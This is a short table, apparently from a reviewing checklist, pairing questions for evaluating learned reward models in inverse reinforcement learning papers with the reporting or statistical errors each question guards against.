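| Does the likelihood come from the frozen reward's own policy? | Crediting the reward with what a jointly trained policy learned |
| Does the table include a fitted inverse temperature and the uniform baseline? | Mistaking a badly scaled reward for a wrong one, or near-random guessing for a good fit |
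| Does the paper separate visited from unvisited states? | Hiding reversed preferences behind a high average correlation |
| In a simulation, does the true reward have its own row? | Missing an error in the behaviour model |
| Do the intervals treat environments or demonstrators as the independent units? | Counting repeated seeds or decisions as new evidence |
| Is the interval narrow enough to support a claim of "no difference"? | Mistaking too little data for equality |
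| Does every blank cell have a reason? | Leaving out an unfavourable result |
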